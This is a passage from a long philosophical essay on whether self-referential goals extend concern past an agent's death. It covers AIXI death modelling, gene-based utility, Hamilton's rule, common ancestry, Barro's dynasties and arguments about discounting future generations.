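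The lowest reward in the perilous environment is 1, so an agent that assumes the worst expects to receive 1 at every step after the predictions run out. The risky policy is then worth ⅔ + ⅔·1 = 4/3, which is more than the 1 the agent would get by playing safe. Solomonoff normalisation instead scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1. The agent then treats the risky action as safe and values the policy at 2.

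| How the agent treats the missing probability | Safe | Risky | Safe, after subtracting 3 | Risky, after subtracting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As death, which always pays 0 | 1 | ⅔ | −2 | −⅓ |
| As death, with its reward lowered by 3 too | 1 | ⅔ | −2 | −7/3 |
| As ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 | 4/3 | −2 | −5/3 |
| By scaling up the other probabilities | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

The choice reverses only in the first row, where the reward for being dead stays at 0 while the other rewards change. The last two rows avoid the reversal by treating a ½ chance of stopping as something other than death, so they are a poor guide to which action to choose if action 2 actually kills the agent half the time.

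Wyeth and Hutter pointed out that the worst-case values can, in principle, be easier to approximate by computer. They did not claim that ignorance by itself justifies pessimism, and suggested that someone might find a better justified way of scaling up the probabilities. Wyeth's summary, *AIXI with general utility functions*, describes the work as an early conference paper without complete proofs. But their doubt about the death interpretation doesn't depend on those proofs. It seems well founded, and it limits what the 2016 theorems show. The theorems describe how an agent behaves if its percepts may stop. It would take a further argument to show that AIXI expects its percepts to stop when something destroys it.

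Ada remains indifferent between L and D either way. A pessimistic agent assumes the worst about the percepts it might still receive. Under both L and D, Ada receives the same percepts before Friday and none afterwards, so pessimism gives her no reason to prefer one to the other.

### Utility that depends on the state of the world

To make a difference between L and D, the function needs a different input. Alex Mennen proposed one in 2012 in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*. Everything that happens depends on the program that generates the world and on what the agent does, so he made these the inputs:

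u(program, actions).

AIXI gives each program a weight and multiplies it by the rewards received. The new agent instead multiplies that weight by the utility of what would happen in the program, including events the agent will never observe. Mennen wanted to stop the agent from tampering with its own percepts, since a forged message does not help a brother who is in danger. The change also lets the utility function assign a value to Saturday.

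Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had the same aim and a more practical method. His dogs were out of sight as he wrote, but he was confident that they were resting in the kitchen, and he cared about their happiness. He judged how they were from his mental model of the house. His agent likewise first learns a model of its environment and then calculates utility from the states of that model. If all that matters is whether some condition holds, the utility of a history *h* is

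u(h) = P(it holds, given h)·u(it holds) + P(it doesn't, given h)·u(it doesn't).

Hibbard assumed that his agent would receive an observation at every step, so he did not need to consider its death. But a model can also predict what happens after the observations end. Suppose Ada assigns a value of 10 to people living well on Saturday and 0 to their not living well. If her model gives a 95 per cent chance that they will be living well if she presses L and a 5 per cent chance if she presses D, then L is worth 9.5 and D is worth 0.5. She presses L, though she will perceive the same things either way. If she had seen somebody cross the wires, she would press D instead.

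The designer of such an agent has to describe what matters before the agent has learned its model, and the learned model may contain nothing that fits the description. Hibbard acknowledged this problem. He supported his approach with examples rather than a general proof.

Death adds another difficulty, because two programs could produce all the same percepts up to Friday and still differ about Saturday. In one, people carry on after Ada dies, and in the other, everything stops when she does. She can't find out by observation which is right, so the programs' relative weights depend only on their lengths. If the second program were three bits shorter, it would have eight times the weight. L and D are equally good in that program, so the gap of 9 between them would shrink to 1, and a better supper worth 2 would be enough to make her choose D. The extra instruction to stop everything would probably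 make the second program longer, but if it didn't, she could never learn from experience that she was wrong.

An agent with this kind of function can still be selfish. The function could depend only on whether Ada's portrait is still hanging, or only on how much pleasure she is feeling. In the second case, L and D would again have the same value.

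## Genes and descendants as the object of a goal

Ada's utility function could depend on her genes instead of her portrait. Parents pass copies of their genes to their children, so copies of Ada's genes can exist long after Friday, as long as there are people to carry them. If she wants as many copies as possible to exist, she prefers L to D, since this goal is self-relational but not existence-requiring.

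However, the goal gives Ada no reason to care how anybody lives. People might have more children in M, where her survivors live badly, than in L, and she would then prefer M. It is also unclear what should count as a copy of *her* genes, and how large a stake she has in someone born three hundred years from now.

### Hamilton's rule

In biology an animal behaves altruistically if it helps others at a cost to itself, and biologists measure both the help and the cost in expected offspring. This definition, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* (2003), leaves motives out. One might expect a gene that causes such behaviour to die out. The biologist W. D. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, explained why it may not. An animal's relatives have often inherited the same gene, so the animal can spread the gene by helping them. According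 to Hamilton's rule, the gene becomes more common if

r·b > c.

Here *c* is the number of offspring the animal gives up, *b* is the number its relative gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For a child or a full sibling *r* is ½, for a grandchild or a half-sibling ¼, and for a first cousin ⅛. Suppose a gene leads Ada to give up one child so that her brother can have three more. Then *r·b* is ½·3 = 1.5, which is more than *c* = 1, so the gene spreads. If she did the same for a first cousin, *r·b* would be 0.375, and the gene would become rarer. Hamilton remarked that an animal acting on this principle would give its life to save more than two brothers.

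He assumed that costs and benefits add up, which they may not if two brothers who help each other achieve more than twice what one can achieve alone. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, examine a version that drops this assumption by redefining *b* and *c* statistically. In their simple model, the redefined cost differs from the cost an experiment would find. The most general version covers all natural selection, even among individuals who are not kin, and according to *The inclusive fitness controversy* there is room for debate about what such an abstract rule explains. Ada can ignore this dispute if she only wants to know how many of her genes a relative carries.

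But relatedness is not simply the proportion of genes that two individuals share. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that chimpanzees share 95 per cent of our genes. For natural selection, what matters is how far two individuals share the genes that *vary* within their population. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* gives a formula that builds in this comparison:

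R = (Q − Q̄) / (1 − Q̄).

Q is the probability that two particular individuals carry the same version of a gene, and Q̄ is the probability that two random members of the population do. Suppose Q̄ is 0.6 and, for simplicity, each person has one copy of the gene. Ada's brother has an even chance of having inherited the same parental copy as Ada. If he didn't, his copy still matches hers with probability 0.6. So Q is ½ + ½·0.6 = 0.8, and R is (Q − Q̄)/(1 − Q̄) = 0.2/0.4 = ½. For a stranger, Q is 0.6 and R is 0. For someone less genetically similar to Ada than average, R can be negative, as *Kinship underlies costly cooperation in Mosuo villages* notes.

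R helps to predict which genes will become more common, but it would be a strange measure of how much people matter. R averages zero over the population, so if Ada weighted people by R, she would see no value in a benefit that everybody else shared equally. She would also regard the deaths of people with a negative R as good news. And she couldn't rank D without some further stipulation, because nobody is left in D and the proportion of people who carry her genes is therefore zero divided by zero. One forum commenter claimed that your genetic fitness falls to 0 if your species goes extinct, which is true if fitness means the number of copies of your genes, but not if it means their share.

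### Ten generations later

Suppose instead that Ada counts the copies that descend from her own. Each of her children gets half her genes, each grandchild gets a quarter on average, and a descendant *n* generations on gets (½)ⁿ on average. After ten generations, or about three hundred years, the average share is 1/1,024.

By then she may have a great many descendants. If everyone in her line has two children, and none of her descendants have children with each other, the expected total after *n* generations is

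2ⁿ·(½)ⁿ = 1.

Ada's stake in each descendant halves with every generation, but her total stake in a generation stays the same if everyone in the line has two children. If everyone has *k* children, her total stake after *n* generations is (k/2)ⁿ, counting her stake in herself as 1. After ten generations this is about 58 if they have three children each, but only 0.06 if they average one and a half, so she should care a great deal about birth rates.

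She may also count relatives who are not her descendants. Dawkins (1979) pointed out that siblings carry their parents' genes just as offspring do. A forum commenter estimated that, in purely genetic terms, you should care roughly 33 times as much about everyone on earth combined as about one sibling. The estimate assumes that each wider circle of relatives is twice as large and half as closely related to you, and it takes 33 doublings to reach eight billion people.

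The method is reasonable, but the circles of relatives grow faster than that. If every couple has two children, you have one sibling, four first cousins and sixteen second cousins, with a relatedness of ½, ⅛ and 1/32. Each circle has four times as many people, each a quarter as related to you, so every circle has a total relatedness of ½. About 17 circles include everybody. To an agent that consistently counts shared genes, the population of the earth is therefore worth about 17 siblings, and the agent would let that population die to save 18.

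All these shares are averages. At any one place in your genome you have two copies, so at most two of your ancestors in a given generation supplied them, as *What is ancestry?* illustrates. People also inherit DNA in long blocks. According to gcbias' *How much of your genome do you inherit from a particular ancestor?* (2013), the chromosomes you got from your mother consist of about 22 + 33(k − 1) blocks from ancestors *k* generations back. She gives you 2ᵏ⁻¹ ancestors in that generation, so many of them supply no block at all. A companion post, *How many genetic ancestors do I have?* (2013), gives the probability that a particular ancestor left you nothing as approximately

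exp(−(22 + 33(k − 1)) / 2ᵏ⁻¹).

For ten generations this is exp(−319/512), or about 54 per cent, so only about 475 of Ada's 1,024 descendants would carry any of her DNA. For fifteen generations it is 97 per cent. The formula leaves out the sex chromosomes and the small amount of DNA that people inherit only from their mothers. These figures fit a comparison in *Counting the genetic ancestors from source populations*. Someone descended from Robert Burns, born in 1759, probably has some of his genes, but someone descended by a single line from Shakespeare, born in 1564, probably has none of his.

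### An ancestor of everyone

Ada's descendants must eventually have children with each other, because after 33 doublings they would outnumber the people alive today. In *Recent common ancestors of all present-day individuals*, Chang (1999) studied a model in which the population has a constant size *n* and everyone has two parents, drawn at random from the previous generation. In this model, the most recent common ancestor of the whole population lived about log₂ n generations ago. About 1.77·log₂ n generations ago, everyone who has any living descendants was an ancestor of the entire present population. For a population of a million, these figures are 20 and 35 generations.

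People mostly have children with somebody who lives nearby, so Rohde, Olson and Chang (2004) included geography and migration in their model in *Modelling the recent common ancestry of all living humans*. Hawks explains in *When did humankind's last common ancestor live?* that this moved the estimated date of the most recent common ancestor from about 1,000 years ago to between 3,000 and 4,000 years ago. The date is still recent because a few links between groups are enough to spread ancestry between them. In *Research on Ancestry*, Olson compares human populations to networks of loosely connected clusters, which can behave much like a single tight cluster. Nobody can check the date directly, and we know little about past migration.

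Hawks also applies the mathematics to the future. If the population stays at eight billion and mixes freely, at least one person alive now will be an ancestor of everyone alive in 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. By Chang's other formula, everyone alive now who still has descendants after about 58 generations will be an ancestor of everyone alive then. Geography would make both take longer.

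If Ada and her worst enemy both want descendants, and both their lines survive the first few generations, every living human will eventually be descended from both of them. They can quarrel over whose grandchildren get the throne, but in the long run they want the same people to exist.

These merging lines also stop the expected share from halving for ever. *Genes and queens* calculates that after 33 generations we should expect to have less than one base pair, or single letter of DNA, from William the Conqueror. This is right for one line of descent, but someone who descends from William along thousands of lines should expect thousands of times as much. In a published *Discussion* (1999) of Chang's paper, Carsten Wiuf and Jotun Hein estimate that in a population of *n* people, each distant ancestor supplies on average 1/(0.8*n*) of a person's genes, which adds up to 1.25 genomes across the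 population. In Chang's model Ada has only about an 80 per cent chance of being an ancestor, so her expected total is still 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 genome.

A person can be an ancestor of everyone in a later population without leaving DNA to any of them. In *The existence and abundance of ghost ancestors in biparental populations*, Gravel and Steel (2014) call such people "super-ghosts". In their simulations, super-ghosts made up about 0.5 per cent of people after 100 generations in a large population, and 1.8 per cent after 2,500 generations in a population of 2,500. All of them had very few descendants for many generations before their lines expanded. But Gravel and Steel also proved that, after enough generations in a large enough population of constant size, almost everyone who is an ancestor of all later people leaves them no DNA. This is because all the copies at each place in the genome eventually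 come, by chance, from a single ancestor, and most people are not that ancestor for any place.

A million people have two million copies of each gene, and each of Ada's copies has a one in two million chance of eventually replacing all the others. If her utility is proportional to the number of copies, she is content with these odds, because the expected number stays the same. If she wants some trace of her DNA to last, she should expect to be disappointed. If she only wants descendants, she loses nothing by being a super-ghost, an ancestor of everyone alive who passed on no DNA to any of them.

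### Copies and types

"Gene" can mean a particular stretch of DNA or a type, a sequence that many stretches can share. Destroying one copy of a gene doesn't destroy the type, just as destroying one dictionary doesn't destroy the words in it. Most people who have the same sequences as Ada didn't get them from her. If she cares about types, her genes can remain common even if her line dies out.

It is hard to explain why she should care only about copies that came from her. Her brother's copies came from their parents, not from her. If she counts them because they share an origin with hers, she should also count her cousins' copies and eventually everyone's, because all human copies of a gene trace back to a single copy. Any boundary she draws between relatives and strangers depends on how far back she chooses to look.

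Suppose, then, that Ada counts every matching sequence. Two strangers have the same letter at about 99.9 per cent of places in their DNA. Ada's daughter got half her DNA from Ada and half from somebody who matches Ada at 99.9 per cent, so she matches Ada at about 99.95 per cent. Ada would let her daughter die to save two strangers, because they count for 1.998 together and her daughter counts for 0.9995. If we use Yudkowsky's figure of a 95 per cent match for chimpanzees, Ada would also let her daughter die to save two chimpanzees.

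She could avoid this by counting only sequences that are rare in the population. Her daughter has an even chance of inheriting each of these, while a stranger almost certainly has none. But then, as before, each generation of her descendants would on average carry fewer of them than the last.

The table compares three versions of the goal, assuming that Ada has two children and that eight billion people are alive. The first two rows count whole genomes, and the last gives a proportion.

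| What Ada wants more of | Everyone lives (L) | All but her children live | Only her children live | Nobody lives (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies descended from hers | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Copies of the same types as hers | About 8 billion | About 8 billion | About 2 | 0 |
| The share of all human genes that descends from hers | 1 in 8 billion | 0 | ½ | Undefined |

If Ada wants as many copies as possible descended from her own genes, the deaths of everyone except her children matter to her only because her children will need partners. If she counts all copies of the same gene types, whoever carries them, her children's deaths barely matter. If she wants her genes to make up the largest possible share of the population's genes, she would welcome the deaths of everyone except her children.

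None of these goals is quite the same as wanting a family. Henrietta Lacks died in 1951, and laboratories around the world still grow cells descended from her tumour. If Ada wanted only copies of her DNA, a large enough culture of her cells would satisfy that goal better than grandchildren would.

### Children who care about their own children

Ada could instead care about her daughter's well-being, and her daughter could care about her own children in the same way. In 1974 the economist Robert Barro used this idea to link each generation to all the later ones. In a simple version with one child per parent, let cₙ be what generation *n* consumes and let β be the weight each parent gives to the child's utility. Then

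U₀ = u(c₀) + β·U₁

U₁ = u(c₁) + β·U₂

and so on. If we substitute each line into the one before it, we get

U₀ = u(c₀) + β·u(c₁) + β²·u(c₂) + …

Ada cares about her great-grandchildren without having to think about them, because she cares about her daughter's utility, which depends on theirs. If β is ½, the tenth generation has a weight of about 0.001, the same as its expected relatedness to her. But this Ada applies the weight to how well her descendants live, so she prefers L to M even if people in M have more children.

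Her concern extends to later generations only if each generation has children and cares about them. If her grandson has no children, or doesn't care about the ones he has, her concern ends with him. It also ends early if she values only her daughter's pleasure and not the other things her daughter values.

Barro was interested in government debt. Suppose a government cuts taxes by $1,000 for each person in Ada's generation, borrows the money, and later taxes the next generation to repay it with interest. If Ada already planned to leave her daughter the amount she thought best, she will save the $1,000 and add it to the bequest. Her daughter can then pay the tax, and neither of them spends more or less than before.

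In 1988 Douglas Bernheim and Kyle Bagwell objected that children have two parents. Suppose Ada's daughter marries Ben's son, and Ada gives the couple $300 while Ben gives them $200. If the government then takes $100 from Ada and gives it to Ben, Ada can cut her gift to $200 and Ben can raise his to $300, leaving all four with as much as they had before. Ben may also have another child who marries into a third family, which has in-laws of its own, and such links soon join almost everyone in one network. No transfer between any two people would then make a difference, income taxes would not discourage work, and prices would not affect what people bought. Bernheim and Bagwell thought these results were plainly false, and concluded that the real world is not even approximately made up of such dynasties.

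This is a serious objection to Barro's prediction about debt, but it weakens Ada's reasons for choosing L less. The absurd results arise only if people give money along the links of the network and adjust their gifts dollar for dollar. A mother may love her daughter and give her nothing because the daughter is richer. Ada will still prefer L if she puts any positive weight on her daughter's future. The network matters more to what she wants for the distant future, because families merge and a concern that passes only from parent to child eventually extends to everybody, much as Chang's result would suggest.

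### Explaining love for one's family

Hamilton's rule probably helps to explain why people love their children and siblings, but this doesn't imply that they want to spread their genes. Hamilton wrote only that each animal should tend to behave in ways that make it appear to be maximising its inclusive fitness, which is roughly its own number of offspring plus its effects on its relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness.

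Yudkowsky describes how an animal can behave this way without having the goal. No human had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, and earlier animals couldn't work out that a fatty meal in autumn would help them have offspring in summer. Instead they evolved to enjoy fatty food. When humans became able to plan far ahead, they planned how to get what they already enjoyed, which is why they invented condoms. He accepts that there could be an agent that cares only about reproductive success and would eat because it knew that starving animals don't reproduce. Ada could be an agent like that, but being a product of natural selection doesn't make her one.

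In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Nate Soares (writing as So8res, 2022) offers some tests. Suppose your children could move from their bodies into computers and would no longer have genomes. Would you protest that this destroyed almost everything of value? Or suppose someone offered to kill you now and turn your atoms into something that would spread your genes as effectively as possible. Most people would be horrified, but an agent who cared only about her genes would accept at once, even though she would not be there to see the result.

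One commenter objected that the example about computers depends on what we mean by fitness. For our ancestors, spreading genes and spreading the information in them were the same thing, so our evolutionary history doesn't settle whether a copy in a computer counts. Soares agrees that evolution gives no definite answer, and adds that we wouldn't much care about the answer if it did. The offer to kill you is the better test, because almost everybody would refuse it whichever definition we use.

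Another commenter noticed that people who mistakenly think they ultimately value money can come to value it more and more. Someone who became convinced that he was a gene-maximiser might likewise come to care more about spreading his genes.

An evolutionary origin does not make parental love selfish, either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, any genetically based trait can evolve if it has the right effects on the genes that influence it, including a disposition to care about others for their own sake. A mother with this disposition prefers L because her daughter lives. Genes help explain why she has this preference, but the preference is about her daughter. If she cares more about this girl because the girl is hers, her love may be what Broad called self-referential altruism.

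### Genes as a basis for values

A few people treat genes as a basis for their values. In one online argument, a man gave less weight to people the more genetically and socially distant they were from him. He said that his concern for his relatives had a kind of nobility because it had helped keep his ancestral line alive for many generations. Another participant asked what he would say to a utilitarian who attributed the idea that everyone's welfare counts equally to evolution, in this case cultural evolution.

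A third participant thought there was an important difference, because ideas can spread by getting people to pass them on, even if they harm the people who hold them. On this view, an idea that leads people to have fewer children and give away their money is like a parasite, and utilitarians are its victims. The participant who had brought up the utilitarian replied that he put a lot of effort into philosophy, which didn't seem to help his genes either, and that he felt no urge to change.

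An idea may leave Ada with fewer descendants, but that doesn't make it bad for her unless she already wants descendants or loses something else she values. Comparing the idea to a parasite assumes that whatever hinders the spread of her genes also harms her. And if an instinct is noble because it long helped our ancestors reproduce, sexual jealousy may be as noble as a mother's love.

The defender of genes also used "gene" to mean any small piece of heritable information, and held that information lasts a long time only by being copied. This makes it easier for Ada to leave something behind, since a recipe or a style of painting would count. But a goal that covers all of these doesn't give children a special place. An opponent also pointed out that two people who each value their own genes have different utility functions if their genes differ, so there is no single goal that everyone has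 from evolution.

Someone else hoped that inclusive fitness could give him one clear goal for settling conflicts among his other values. A commenter told him he would end up spending all his time donating sperm. He replied that he was thinking of roughly the next billion years, and that the best way to pursue the goal over that period would probably be to advance science and help humanity spread through the universe, which he would be happy to support. He seems to have chosen that period because it led to answers he already liked.

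## From self-based goals to the distant future

The man who wanted inclusive fitness to guide him began with a goal about his own genes and ended up hoping that humanity would spread through the universe. If that reasoning works, other self-referential goals might lead just as far. With its steps filled in, the argument is:

1. Ada has a self-referential goal.
2. Events after her death affect how well that goal is fulfilled.
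3. The weight she gives to those events does not fade to almost nothing as they become more distant.
4. She can influence them.
5. There is no limit beyond which more of what she wants stops mattering to her.
6. So she should maximise a utility function over the distant future.

Read literally, the conclusion is too easy to reach, because it holds even for Greta, the saver whose death utility is constant. She already maximises a function over whole world-histories, which include the distant future, but her function assigns no importance to what happens then. The conclusion is interesting only if it means that differences in the distant future often outweigh differences in Ada's own lifetime.

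Premises 3 to 5 are matters of degree. If Ada gives a distant year a thousandth of the weight she gives this year, her choice has to make a thousand times as much difference in that distant year to count equally.

### Wanting to stay alive

If Ada wants only pleasant experiences, the argument fails at premise 2, because nothing that happens on Saturday can affect them.

The goal of survival is less simple. Nora wants to live as long as possible and values each year of life equally. Premise 2 is false of her too, since nothing that happens after her death can lengthen her life. But she cares about any distant year in which she might still be alive.

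Suppose Nora has a 1 per cent chance of dying each year, however old she gets. Her chance of being alive in 1,000 years is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

so that is the weight she gives to year 1,000. Her expected remaining life is 1/0.01 = 100 years. To find how much of it lies beyond year 1,000, we multiply her chance of getting that far by the 100 years she could then expect, which gives about a day and a half. Halving her risk of death for this year alone would add about six months. Nora isn't impatient, but she should still put a safer car well ahead of anything that would improve the world a thousand years from now.

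This changes if she might live indefinitely. If her risk of dying is one in a million a year, the weight on year 1,000 is 0.999 and her expected remaining life is a million years. She doesn't have to be confident that her risk is so low. If she thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is one in a million a year, and that otherwise it is 1 per cent a year, the weight on year 1,000 is about 0.01. Her expected remaining life is then about 10,100 years, nearly all of it from the unlikely case in which her risk is one in a million.

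Her yearly risk of dying might also fall over time. If it is 1 per cent this year and halves every year after that, she has about a 98 per cent chance of never dying, and her expected remaining life is infinite. But a plan that gives her only a 1 per cent chance of living for ever also has an infinite expectation, so she can't use expected years of life to choose between the two. She could instead rank plans by the chance of never dying, or value later years less and less so that the total stays finite.

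An agent like this has a selfish reason to care about the climate in ten thousand years, because it expects to be alive then. But if it learned that it would die on Friday whatever it did, it would be indifferent between L and D.

### Legacies and genes

Premise 2 is true if Ada wants her portrait to hang permanently. Suppose she cares as much about year 1,000 as about next year. If fire, theft and redecoration give the portrait a 1 per cent chance of destruction each year, its expected remaining life is 100 years and the weight on year 1,000 is 0.00004, the same numbers as Nora's. A legacy extends Ada's concern into the distant future only if it is likely to last that long.

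Premise 4 is often doubtful. Ada can pay for a better frame, but she can't control what a town council will do in three hundred years. The choice between L and D is unusual, because if nobody is left on Saturday, nobody will admire the portrait in any later century.

Premise 5 depends on what she wants. She might want the portrait to hang for five hundred years and not care what happens to it after that. Or she might care about every year it hangs, but about each one less than the one before. If *n* years of hanging are worth n/(n + 100) to her, the first hundred years are worth ½ and the first 900 are worth 0.9. All later years together add at most 0.1.

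If Ada wants copies of her genes, premise 3 can be true, since the expected number of copies doesn't fall as long as everyone in her line has two children. She could also want any number of copies, whereas a goal about her genes' *share* of the human total is capped at 1.

| Goal | 2. Do later events matter? | 3. Does their weight last? | 4. Can she influence them? | 5. Does more always matter? |
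|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | Not after her death | Only while she may be alive | Only while she may be alive | Perhaps |
| Survival | Not after her death | Only if her risk of death is very low | Yes, by staying alive | Yes, if each year counts equally |
| Legacy | Yes | If it is durable and she doesn't discount | Sometimes | Depends on the legacy |
| Number of gene copies | Yes | For a whole generation, if her line keeps up its numbers | Mostly through whether people survive | Yes |

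So for legacies and genes, much depends on premise 3. Economists and philosophers have given several arguments for discounting later outcomes, and these arguments don't all support the same rate.

### Two per cent a year

In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), the anthropologist Alan Rogers tried to work out how much natural selection would lead people to discount the future. Suppose a woman can give up something that would help her survive now, so that her daughter gets similar help one generation later. By then the daughter will be as old as her mother is today and have as many childbearing years ahead of her. By Hamilton's rule, a gene for making this sacrifice breaks even only if the daughter gains twice as much as the mother loses.

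Let *T* be the length of a generation in years and *i* the yearly rate at which the benefit must grow. If the population is constant,

e^(iT) = 2, so i = (ln 2)/T.

Rogers took *T* to be 28.9 years, using data from Taiwan in 1906, which makes *i* about 2.4 per cent. If the population is growing, we add its growth rate. He argued that long-term interest rates, after inflation, should settle near the same figure, and thought they roughly do.

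This version assumes that the mother knows who will benefit. Rogers also worked out a version in which the benefit, when it arrives, goes to whichever relative it would help most in terms of the mother's genes, possibly the mother herself. Using birth records from nineteenth-century Utah, he calculated that a woman of 20 should discount the next five years at 5.9 per cent a year, and should value help that arrives when she is 40 at about half its face value. For delays of more than fifty years, people of every age should use a rate of about 2 per cent.

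Robson and Szentes (2008), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection: Comment*, praised Rogers's approach but rejected his rate of 2 per cent. One of their objections is that no single interest rate can make all such gifts break even. A mother of 20 saving for her newborn daughter to use at 20 needs a rate of about 3.5 per cent for the benefit to double in time, while a mother of 30 saving for her newborn daughter to use at 30 needs about 2.3 per cent. If the market pays 3 per cent, the first mother should save nothing in this way and the second should save more than Rogers's condition allows. In their example, mothers make gifts to their children, but none of the kind from which Rogers derived his rate.

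They also objected that he valued all children alike, although a child who receives a gift is more likely to survive and reproduce than one who doesn't, and that he ignored the chance that a child will die before the gift arrives. These are good objections to the particular figure, but they don't refute the idea that a parent's stake in a child is about half her stake in herself. That idea depends on sexual reproduction. In a model with only one sex, *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* derives an interest rate equal to the population growth rate, which is zero if the population is constant.

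Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, left out gifts to children and asked how selection would shape the choice between having a child now and having one later. Someone who waits may die first, and other people's descendants multiply in the meantime. Selection therefore favours discounting at the death rate plus the rate of population growth. For most of human history, growth was close to zero and the yearly risk of death ran from about 1 per cent at age ten to 4 per cent at sixty. But some studies of people today find discount rates of 12 to 20 per cent.

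They suggested that disasters which strike everyone at once may help to explain the gap. Suppose a population grows by 2 per cent a year for a century, to about seven times its original size, and then a famine kills six people in seven. The population doesn't grow in the long run, but the famine cuts every family line by the same proportion, so people who delayed having children don't catch up. They fell behind by 2 per cent a year during the century, on top of their risk of dying. The rate in this invented example would still be well short of 12 per cent.

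The death rate matters here, as it does to Nora, because it reduces the value of things a person has to be alive for. Once Ada is dead, her risk of dying can't make her grandchildren less likely to benefit from something.

Rogers's rate seems more relevant to Saturday, since it applies to gifts that outlast the giver. At 2.4 per cent a year, a benefit in 1,000 years has a weight of about one in 26 billion. But this weight is right only for a benefit of fixed size, such as a sum of money. If Ada leaves $1,000 to be divided among her 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation, each gets about a dollar and carries about a thousandth of her genes, so the gift is worth about a dollar to her. If she instead keeps all 1,024 of them alive, their shares add up to the equivalent of one full set of her genes. L benefits every descendant she will have, so a gene-maximiser can accept Rogers's calculation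 and still care as much about the tenth generation as about the first.

### Partiality towards nearer generations

An evolutionary explanation of discounting doesn't justify it. Most moral philosophers think it's wrong to care less about people just because they live later. In *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, Mogensen defends an exception based on kinship. (Economists use δ for the yearly rate at which the weight on later people's welfare falls.) The next generation will be our children, or our nieces and nephews. Under common-sense morality, we may favour them over strangers, favour our grandchildren a little less, and favour each later generation less again. Mogensen compares this to caring more about his wife than about anyone else, which doesn't require him to think other people have a lower moral status. He doesn't assume that kinship must be genetic.

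Parfit raised two problems for this idea. One was that a discount for kinship couldn't apply to every kind of effect, because he thought our relationships to people make no difference when we inflict grave harm on them. Mogensen finds that hard to believe. Many people would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but they would have a much stronger reason not to if the one were their own child.

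Parfit's other point, which is more important for the distant future, is that we owe some concern to strangers, and our descendants shouldn't count for less than strangers do. Only the extra weight we give to relatives fades over the generations. So the discount rate has to fall towards zero, and the weight on later people has to level off.

Mogensen accepts this and uses it to test particular rates. The economist William Nordhaus has used a rate of 1.5 per cent in his work on climate change. Over 500 years, this rate reduces the weight on a person's welfare to 1/1,710, and over 1,000 years to about one in three million. Anyone who gives their own descendants a weight of 1/1,710 must value a benefit to one of us more than the same benefit to each of 1,710 strangers alive today. Mogensen considers this excessive clan loyalty. He thinks the weight should probably never fall below 1/500.

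Even at a weight of 1/500, the distant future counts for a great deal. A future generation of eight billion people would count for as much as 16 million people do now, and 500 such generations for as much as everyone now alive. Mogensen concludes that we may have to make very great sacrifices for later people after all.

A Norwegian may be no more closely related to a Bangladeshi farmer alive today than to one alive in 2300, in which case kinship gives the Norwegian no reason to favour the first. Mogensen suggests considering the point of view of everyone alive now, taken together. Suppose three children are drowning, and two mothers can save any two of them, but only by working together. Each mother has one child in the water. Neither cares more about the other's child than about the third, but it seems that together they have most reason to save their own two. Similarly, all of us together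 may have reason to put the next generation first, because it will consist of our children. Mogensen admits that he hasn't explained exactly how a group comes to have reasons that its members lack.

None of this puts a lower limit on the weight Ada gives to later people. That limit comes from the concern we owe to strangers, which a purely self-referential agent may lack. If she cares about her descendants only because they are related to her, she gives them only the extra weight due to kinship, which can shrink towards zero depending on how she measures the relationship and how many relatives she has. An ordinary parent who accepts Mogensen's argument would therefore have a firmer reason to care about the year 3000 than Ada would if her concern for relatives faded as they became more distantly related.

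### Not knowing what day it is

Economists usually assume that the discount rate is constant, so the weight on later outcomes falls by the same proportion each year. Spohn's *Indexical utility* (2024) gives a new argument for this assumption, based on the difference between "in a week" and a calendar date. If today is 1 November, getting $100 in a week is the same as getting it on 8 November. Tomorrow, "in a week" will mean 9 November. Ada can go on attaching the same value to "$100 in a week" while the value she attaches to "$100 on 8 November" rises, only because that date is getting closer.

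The values also come apart if she doesn't know the date. Suppose a good supper is worth 100 to Ada if she gets it today, 80 if she gets it tomorrow and 72 if she gets it the day after. The first day's delay multiplies the value by 0.8 and the second by 0.9, so her discount rate isn't constant. Now suppose she thinks it equally likely that today is Thursday or Wednesday. Then

a supper on Thursday is worth ½·100 + ½·80 = 90

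a supper on Friday is worth ½·80 + ½·72 = 76.

Moving the supper from Thursday to Friday multiplies its value by 76/90, or about 0.84. If she knew what day it was, the figure would be either 0.8 or 0.9. Spohn assumes that being unsure of the date shouldn't affect the discount, so the figure must be one of those two. But it is always a weighted average of them, with some weight on each, so it can equal one only if both are the same. His assumption therefore requires a constant discount rate.

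The arithmetic is correct, but it is hard to see why Ada should accept the assumption. If she doesn't know whether a delay will reduce the value by a fifth or a tenth, 0.84 looks like a good answer. Spohn defends the assumption as reasonable but not as following from the rest, and he is unsure how much his argument adds to the older ones.

The argument also doesn't show how high the rate should be. An agent who gives all times equal weight passes the test too, because both of her numbers are 1. But if the rate has to be constant, it matters a great deal whether it is zero, because even at 0.1 per cent a year the weight falls to 0.37 by year 1,000 and to less than 0.00005 by year 10,000. Mogensen's discount for kinship would break the rule, because it levels off.

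The better-known argument for a constant rate is that, with any other, Ada's preferences between two dates may reverse as those dates approach, and somebody could exploit the reversal by trading with her. (Rogers pointed out that the rate can vary without causing reversals if it depends on her age and not on the length of the delay.) This argument has little force for the years after her death. To reverse a preference about the 2500s, she would have to want something else later, and she will not exist after Friday.

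### If nobody came after us

Other philosophers have argued that we already care more about the future than we realise. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks you to imagine that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after your death. He thinks most of us would be horrified. He expects few people to be indifferent because they won't be there, or to weigh the joy the asteroid would prevent against the suffering before deciding whether to welcome it. Scheffler explains this horror partly by a close link between valuing something and wanting it to last, and partly by our love for particular people.

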